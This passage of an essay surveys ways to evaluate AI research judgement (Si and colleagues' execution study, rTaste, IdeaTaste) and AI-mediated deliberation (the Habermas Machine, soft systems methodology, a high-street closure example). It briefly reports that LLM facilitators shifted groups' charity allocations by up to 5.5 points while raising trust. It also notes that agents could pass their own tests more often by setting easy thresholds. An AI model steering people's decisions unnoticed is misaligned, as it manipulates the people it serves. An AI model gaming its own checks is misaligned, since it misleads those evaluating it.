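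In most cases, an idea's score on paper correlated only weakly with its score after the work was done, and for the model's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. For anyone who wants to grade framing, this is a bigger problem than the overall drop in scores, because a tester could subtract a drop that was the same for every idea. Noise from small review panels probably weakened these correlations, but a tester who used the early scores to choose which ideas to fund would still have gained little.

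These results describe a model from 2024 and cover only ideas for new ways of prompting language models. They are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the reviewers' difficulty remains. Today's models write more polished research proposals, which may make it even harder to tell promised results from likely ones. The same caution applies to METR's scores for evaluation designs, unless someone runs the designs.

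Finding out was expensive. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and the reviewers $50 per review, so the cost without computing was roughly

(43 × 103 × $20) + (43 × $600) + (181 × $50) ≈ $123,000

or nearly $2,900 per idea. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict results from proposals, which would be far cheaper if the predictions were good enough.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

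In October 2026, six newer models made such predictions about experiments of their own. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, ran the most informative test from this year in which the agent chooses the research question. Researchers often use "taste" to mean the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing. The test had five steps:

1. The agent reads one of seven recent NLP papers and its code, with no suggestion about what to study next.
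2. It proposes five small experiments. For each, it registers a hypothesis and a threshold that a stated result must pass.
3. It forecasts the chance that each experiment will pass its threshold, and ranks the five by how much they are worth pursuing.
4. A separate agent attempts all five, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each.
5. Three model auditors judge whether each experiment was sound and rate its research value.

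Step 4 is the best part of the design because running only the agent's preferred experiments would not have shown whether the rejected ones were any worse.

Each model worked on every paper once alone and once as a team, except for one run that a provider refused. The runs produced 415 experiments in total, of which 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About two thirds of the 415 built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5 per cent opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models wrote down the same check first in all eight of their runs.

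| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Passed their own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 38% |

The last column would be a very poor measure of research judgement, because an agent could pass more often by asking easy questions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed less often partly because they set themselves stricter tests. In one case, four runs tested the same hypothesis. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, and the fourth set it at 8 and failed, although the reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

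The agents were not clearly good at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But simply choosing the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points and a confidence interval from −8 to 15. The agents tended to write down their obvious ideas first and then rank the list in roughly that order.

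Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the experiment passes and 0 if it doesn't

Each forecast is scored by its squared error, so a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, a fifth lower than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the registered experiments, did about as well. Designing the experiments and searching the literature gave the agents no measurable advantage in predicting the results.

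This result has several limitations. Models supplied every label. No human researchers took part, and they might also rank their ideas in the order they thought of them. The agents knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. The auditors also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so an agent that preferred a strange but promising experiment could score lower. And the agents' choices were limited to the neighbourhood of one paper and 45 minutes of computing, which is much narrower than choosing a research programme.

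A model working alone proposed, ran and checked five experiments for $15.31 on average, or about $3 per experiment. That is roughly a thousandth of what Si and colleagues paid per idea, though each experiment tests far less. If small pilots turn out to predict which large projects succeed, testers could check many questions this way.

### Later research as the judge

Another way to judge a research question is to see whether anyone later takes it up. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research literature in four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026. It and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) are part of a recent shift from grading ideas one at a time to comparing whole collections.

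Zhong and colleagues compared both the sources and the ideas. For a proposal and a paper, the overlap in sources is

overlap = number of works that both cite ÷ number of works that either cites

For ideas, a model judge compared five parts of each document: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that part)

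If half of the human papers had a match on the problem, the problem would have a weight of 1. If one in sixteen had a match on the plan, the plan would have a weight of 4.

Human papers don't match one another closely either. In research on machine learning systems, other papers from 2026 covered only 13.6 per cent of the weighted parts of a typical human paper. The agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level for sources and 18 per cent for ideas. They matched people far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, they could identify the research area but had trouble deciding what to do in it.

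I would treat the ranking of models with suspicion.

Models trained before 2026 generally matched more human ideas than later ones, even though the later models may have seen some of the papers. With one method, on machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32 per cent. The newer models include small, cheap ones, but research judgement probably didn't get worse. Vaguer proposals may be easier to match, which could explain the older models' higher scores.

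A measure of agreement gives no credit to a good proposal whose question everyone else missed. To check whether this happens, Zhong and colleagues had experts compare proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that they were weaker rather than good ideas that people had overlooked. But this check relies on expert opinions of work that nobody has carried out, and Si and colleagues found that such opinions predict results poorly.

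Publication is a noisy measure of quality. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The agents could also read literature only up to a cutoff date. Many papers from early 2026 must have been under way before then, so their authors knew about work that the agents couldn't read.

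Waiting longer would give a better idea of which questions mattered, but the answer might come too late to be useful. The Chicago art students' careers took years to develop. The Stanford execution study was much shorter, but by the time its results were reported in June 2025, newer models had already overtaken the one that produced the ideas. A five-year follow-up of today's models would teach us something about how to recognise a good question, but it would be almost no help in choosing a model.

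A tester could combine quick and slow measures. Experts could grade 200 proposals on paper, and the tester could then pay researchers to carry out 20 of them, chosen at random so that some low-rated ones are included. At the Stanford rates, this would cost about $57,000. Comparing the grades with the results would show how well the grades predict results, and therefore how far to trust them for the other 180.

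This works for research because different people can try different ideas at the same time, whereas a council gets only one attempt at its high street.

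## Contested goals and judgement by the people affected

Traders and residents may want different things from a council's plan for their high street. GDPval could rely on expert panels because nurses or accountants largely agree on what good work looks like. When people disagree about what counts as an improvement, experts can still predict what a plan would do, but they have no special authority to judge whether the result would be better. The alternative is to ask the people affected whether they can accept the plan.

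### Soft systems methodology on a Saturday street

Peter Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster University started work on soft systems methodology in 1969, after ordinary systems engineering had failed on management problems where people disagreed about the purpose. It is one of several problem structuring methods, which help a group negotiate what needs to change without assuming that one version of the problem is correct.

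Suppose a council is thinking of closing its high street to cars on Saturdays. Traders fear losing customers who drive, and residents want somewhere to meet. The classic version of the method has seven steps:

1. A facilitator talks to the traders, the residents and the council without deciding what the problem is.
2. The group describes the situation, including who holds power and who distrusts whom.
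3. It writes a "root definition" for each point of view, which states what the street would be for if that view were the only one.
4. It works out what activities each version of the street would need.
5. It compares these models with what happens on the street now.
6. It debates which changes would be both desirable and feasible.
7. It acts, which creates a new situation to examine.

In 1975 David Smyth, a researcher in Checkland's department, noticed that the method worked best when a root definition covered six elements, whose initials spell CATWOE.

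| Element | The street as a place to trade | The street as a place to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Customers (who benefits) | Traders and shoppers | Residents |
| Actors (who does the work) | Shop staff and delivery drivers | Volunteers and performers |
| Transformation | Passers-by become paying customers | A road becomes somewhere to spend time |
| Worldview | A town centre depends on its takings | A town centre belongs to the people who live there |
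| Owner | The council | The council |
| Environmental constraints | Rents, parking and online shops | Weather, noise rules and traffic law |

The trading model needs deliveries, a way for shoppers to arrive and a way to check takings. The meeting model needs seats and little traffic. The group compares the models with the real street and finds that it has no seats, that most deliveries come before nine and that nobody records Saturday takings. Both the traders' fears and the residents' hopes have been guesses. The group might then agree to close the street after nine on the first Saturday of each month for half a year, keep the disabled parking at one end, and stop the closures if takings fall by more than a tenth.

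Checkland called this kind of agreement an accommodation. The change has to make sense in light of the models, and these particular people have to be able to live with it. The traders and residents still disagree about whether the street is for trade or for meeting. The naval departments that designed Murray's battleship also compromised, but they agreed on what the ship was for.

Critics found the seven steps too linear. Checkland agreed, and by 1990 he had replaced them with four looser activities.

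The evidence that problem structuring methods work consists largely of case reports. In 2004 John Mingers and Jonathan Rosenhead reviewed 51 published applications, including hospital outpatient services, livestock planning in Nepal and a model of the San Francisco Zoo. These reports show that many kinds of organisation can use the methods. They are much weaker evidence that the methods help, because people are more likely to write up a project that went well, and nobody knows what the same group would have agreed in an ordinary meeting.

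A controlled trial would need many groups with similar disputes, some of them randomly assigned to use the method. It would also need a measure of success, but the parties disagree about what counts as success. Asking them whether they accept the outcome favours a method designed to produce acceptance. It is also hard to separate the effect of the method from the facilitator's skill. Using a language model as the mediator removes this last problem, because a researcher can give hundreds of groups the same mediator.

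### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind ran an experiment of this sort with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained two copies of it to draft statements that a divided group could endorse. They named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part, typically in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

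1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many candidate statements from the group's opinions.
3. The other model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and the system combined these rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The participants ranked the leading statements and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

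To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. According to the paper's summary, outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges found its statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

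Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking people before and after whether they agreed with a position:

group agreement = size of the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree

A group split three to two scores 20 percentage points, and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one group out of five. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

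So mediation seems to have produced convergence that exposure to other views did not. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, because Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The experiment tested whether a model could find wording that a group would endorse, which is only part of what Checkland's method does. The researchers had already chosen the questions, and each came with a position to agree or disagree with. Participants could not reply that the voting age was the wrong thing to discuss, whereas the group in the Saturday street case could discover that it needed to know the takings. No public policy depended on the answers.

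Tessler and colleagues also consider whether agreement is worth pursuing at all. They reply that a group statement can set out several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Such a statement is close to an accommodation, but an accommodation also commits people to action.

### Later tests and successors

No independent replication of the comparison with human mediators seems to have been published. The most similar large experiment also came from Google DeepMind and used a different task. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide a budget among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. Each group talked in a live text chat for five minutes per round. One study, with 204 participants, compared three models as facilitators. The other, with 675 participants, compared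 two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred it, mainly because they found it more inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where this steering occurred.

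This result doesn't refute the earlier one. The Habermas Machine was specially trained, worked through private messages and gave people time to criticise a draft. Parisi and colleagues also gave more weight to the allocations of groups that agreed, so even groups without a facilitator had a reason to converge. But their experiment is good evidence that people's preference for a process is no substitute for measuring what it achieved.

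Other researchers have tried to include more people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, then across the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. Tessler and colleagues concede that optimising a single statement for endorsement by a very large group might produce something short and bland, and that the layered version still needs testing. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion.

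### A pleasing frame or a sound one

Traders and residents might both endorse a plan for "a street that works for everyone" because each group reads its own meaning into the phrase. They would rate the plan highly at that point, but the dispute would return once someone had to decide where the delivery vans should go.

Several critics of the Habermas Machine have raised versions of this worry. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), Flechtner adds that the rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine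 found wording that nobody minded.

Flechtner proposes a measure that could tell these apart, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, people rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a smaller set of policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate. Then

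index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

Suppose a trader and a resident disagree about both the considerations (a correlation of −0.5) and the policies (−0.4). The gap between the two correlations is 0.1, so this pair alone would score 0.8. Two other people largely agree on the considerations (0.6) but hardly agree on the policies (0.1), so their gap is 0.5 and their score is 0. The index thus gives a high score to people who want different things for correspondingly different reasons, so it suits an accommodation better than a measure of agreement would.

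It has weaknesses too. Somebody has to choose the statements and the policies, and a list that leaves out the takings would miss what the group on the Saturday street most needed to learn. The second pair may also be reasonable people who weigh the same considerations differently. And a group can reason consistently from a false belief, which the Habermas Machine wouldn't catch either, since it doesn't check facts.

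Supporters of participatory judgement can reasonably reply that citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, which lets people correct factual mistakes without handing the decision to the experts. Checkland's method includes a partial safeguard too, because a change has to fit the conceptual models as well as please the group. Testers can also use a standard other than satisfaction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares changes in people's views after they talk to an AI model with changes in deliberative polls on the same proposals, where participants receive balanced briefing materials and time for discussion. The comparison depends on the quality of the polls, but a model can't raise its score simply by being agreeable.

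Satisfaction is still a common measure. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares three ways of consulting people about AI, and its three preregistered hypotheses all concern satisfaction and procedural justice.

Testers can also measure whether people accept decisions that go against what they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 181 participants decisions on topics such as the minimum wage that went against their stated preferences. Participants who first explored a display of other people's views, with recordings of the experiences behind them, rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more than those who did not. This is close to what Checkland's test requires, because it separates accepting a decision from agreeing with it. But the decisions did not take effect, so participants gave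 up nothing by accepting them.

### Two proposals from 2026

A tester needs to know whether the goals are in dispute before consulting anybody. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) offers a way to diagnose how wicked a problem is. It uses the same two dimensions as Hoppe and Turnbull, certainty of knowledge and agreement on goals, but also matches each type of problem with a way to evaluate AI.

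| Causes and effects | Goals | Example | Suggested evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | Agreed | Turning wind turbines to produce the most energy | Ordinary performance tests |
| Understood | Contested | Cameras that detect poachers but also record local people | Show the trade-offs between goals |
| Uncertain | Agreed | Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration | Stress tests under different possible conditions |
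| Uncertain | Contested | AI-driven precision farming | All of the above, with monitoring and a way to reverse course |

For contested goals, Pérez-Ortiz recommends a Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that nobody can improve for one goal without making them worse for another. Suppose traders and residents mark three plans for the high street out of 10. Traders give the plans 9, 6 and 5, and residents give them 3, 6 and 5. The third plan is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the second. The frontier doesn't settle which of the first two is better, but it shows the council that picking the second over the first would lower the traders' mark by 3 and raise the residents' mark by 3.

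The diagnostic helps testers decide when an expert panel is enough, but its answers depend on whom they ask. A park authority that consults only its rangers could easily classify the poaching cameras as a problem with agreed goals. Turnbull and Hoppe warned that a dominant group can make a problem look settled. At a minimum, the tester should put the question about goals separately to each group the system would affect.

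The other proposal is to keep evaluating a system while people use it. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that a single score hides whose values a model expresses, and that models, people and institutions keep changing one another in cycles she calls Machine–Society–Human Loops. Her World Values Benchmark compares the distribution of a model's answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, for example, the model she tested gave answers closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

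Johnson wants evaluation to reveal values without prescribing them, so her approach doesn't settle who should judge the results. Pérez-Ortiz supplies another part of the process by treating every deployed system as provisional, with conditions for changing or withdrawing it that people set in advance. On the high street, the two ideas could combine as follows:

1. Before an AI system drafts a plan for the Saturday closure, each group writes down what it would count as an improvement and what would make it want to stop.
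2. The groups read the plan and say whether they can accept it, and why.
3. After three months, the council reports the takings and visitor numbers and asks the groups again.
4. The groups may revise their criteria, but the council keeps the original ones and reports the results against both.

Keeping both sets matters because people may learn something from the trial, or may just get used to a worse street. The process is slow, so it would suit a council checking its own plan far better than a company comparing ten models before a release.

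### People with no vote

Drivers from the next town also use the high street, and today's children will use it as adults. An accommodation may burden these people without their agreement. The participants can reach agreement more easily by shifting burdens onto people who are absent, for instance by sending the Saturday traffic past a school in another district.

Choosing participants at random helps with part of this. For one experiment, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social background and region. But random selection among adults in one country excludes children and people abroad, and a small sample may include nobody from the group a policy would harm most.

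A summary can also leave out the views of people who took part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions. The Habermas Machine did better on its own measure. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But those groups had only about five members. To check larger groups, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Researchers can then compare how well a summary represents the people who said yes with how well it represents everyone else.

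Flechtner's results give reason to doubt that models can speak for absent people. In 1,980 runs, five AI agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones for qualities such as respect and justification, but their starting views were only about a third as varied as people's. With the most detailed instructions, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by 0.03, compared with 0.10 for human assemblies. In a pilot of 60 discussions, agents with assigned personas began with more varied views than people did, but the index still didn't improve.

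The models in those runs date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, a model could usefully list who is missing and what they might object to. The organisers could then ask those people, since it would be a mistake to treat the model's guess as their consent.

An expert panel doesn't give absent people a vote either. Its members might feel a professional duty to consider them, while neighbours bargaining over a street may not, but nobody outside the panel can enforce that duty. Publishing a list of the people left out, with the likely effects on each group, would at least let others challenge either kind of judgement.

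### Whether the judgement would repeat

Tessler and colleagues found that group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points in three separate sets of participants, and rose again in the representative sample. Every group in that sample discussed the same nine questions, which let the researchers check whether groups that never met changed their views in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The evidence was marginal for three of the five questions, and the same team ran all of these tests.

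Sampling alone can make a small panel's verdict unreliable. If 60 per cent of a town would accept a plan, the margin of error for a random panel of 12 is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 12) ≈ 28 percentage points

so one panel could easily reject a plan that another would approve. Bringing the margin down to 10 points takes about 93 people. That is affordable for a survey but too many for one of Checkland's discussions, and splitting them into eight groups introduces another source of variation, because each group may talk its way to a different view.

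Some of this variation may be legitimate. Another set of traders and residents might choose a Sunday market instead of a Saturday closure, and both could be real accommodations. A council needs only one workable agreement, so it can accept this variation. The variation is a bigger problem for someone comparing two AI systems, who has to know whether the better result came from the system or from the particular people who took part.

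The tester could deal with this by recruiting several groups at random from the same town and assigning half of them to each system. If acceptance varies as much among groups using the same system as between the two systems, the tester has found no difference worth reporting. The tester could also ask everyone six months later whether they still accept what they agreed to. By then the street would have been closed on several Saturdays, and the traders would know their takings.
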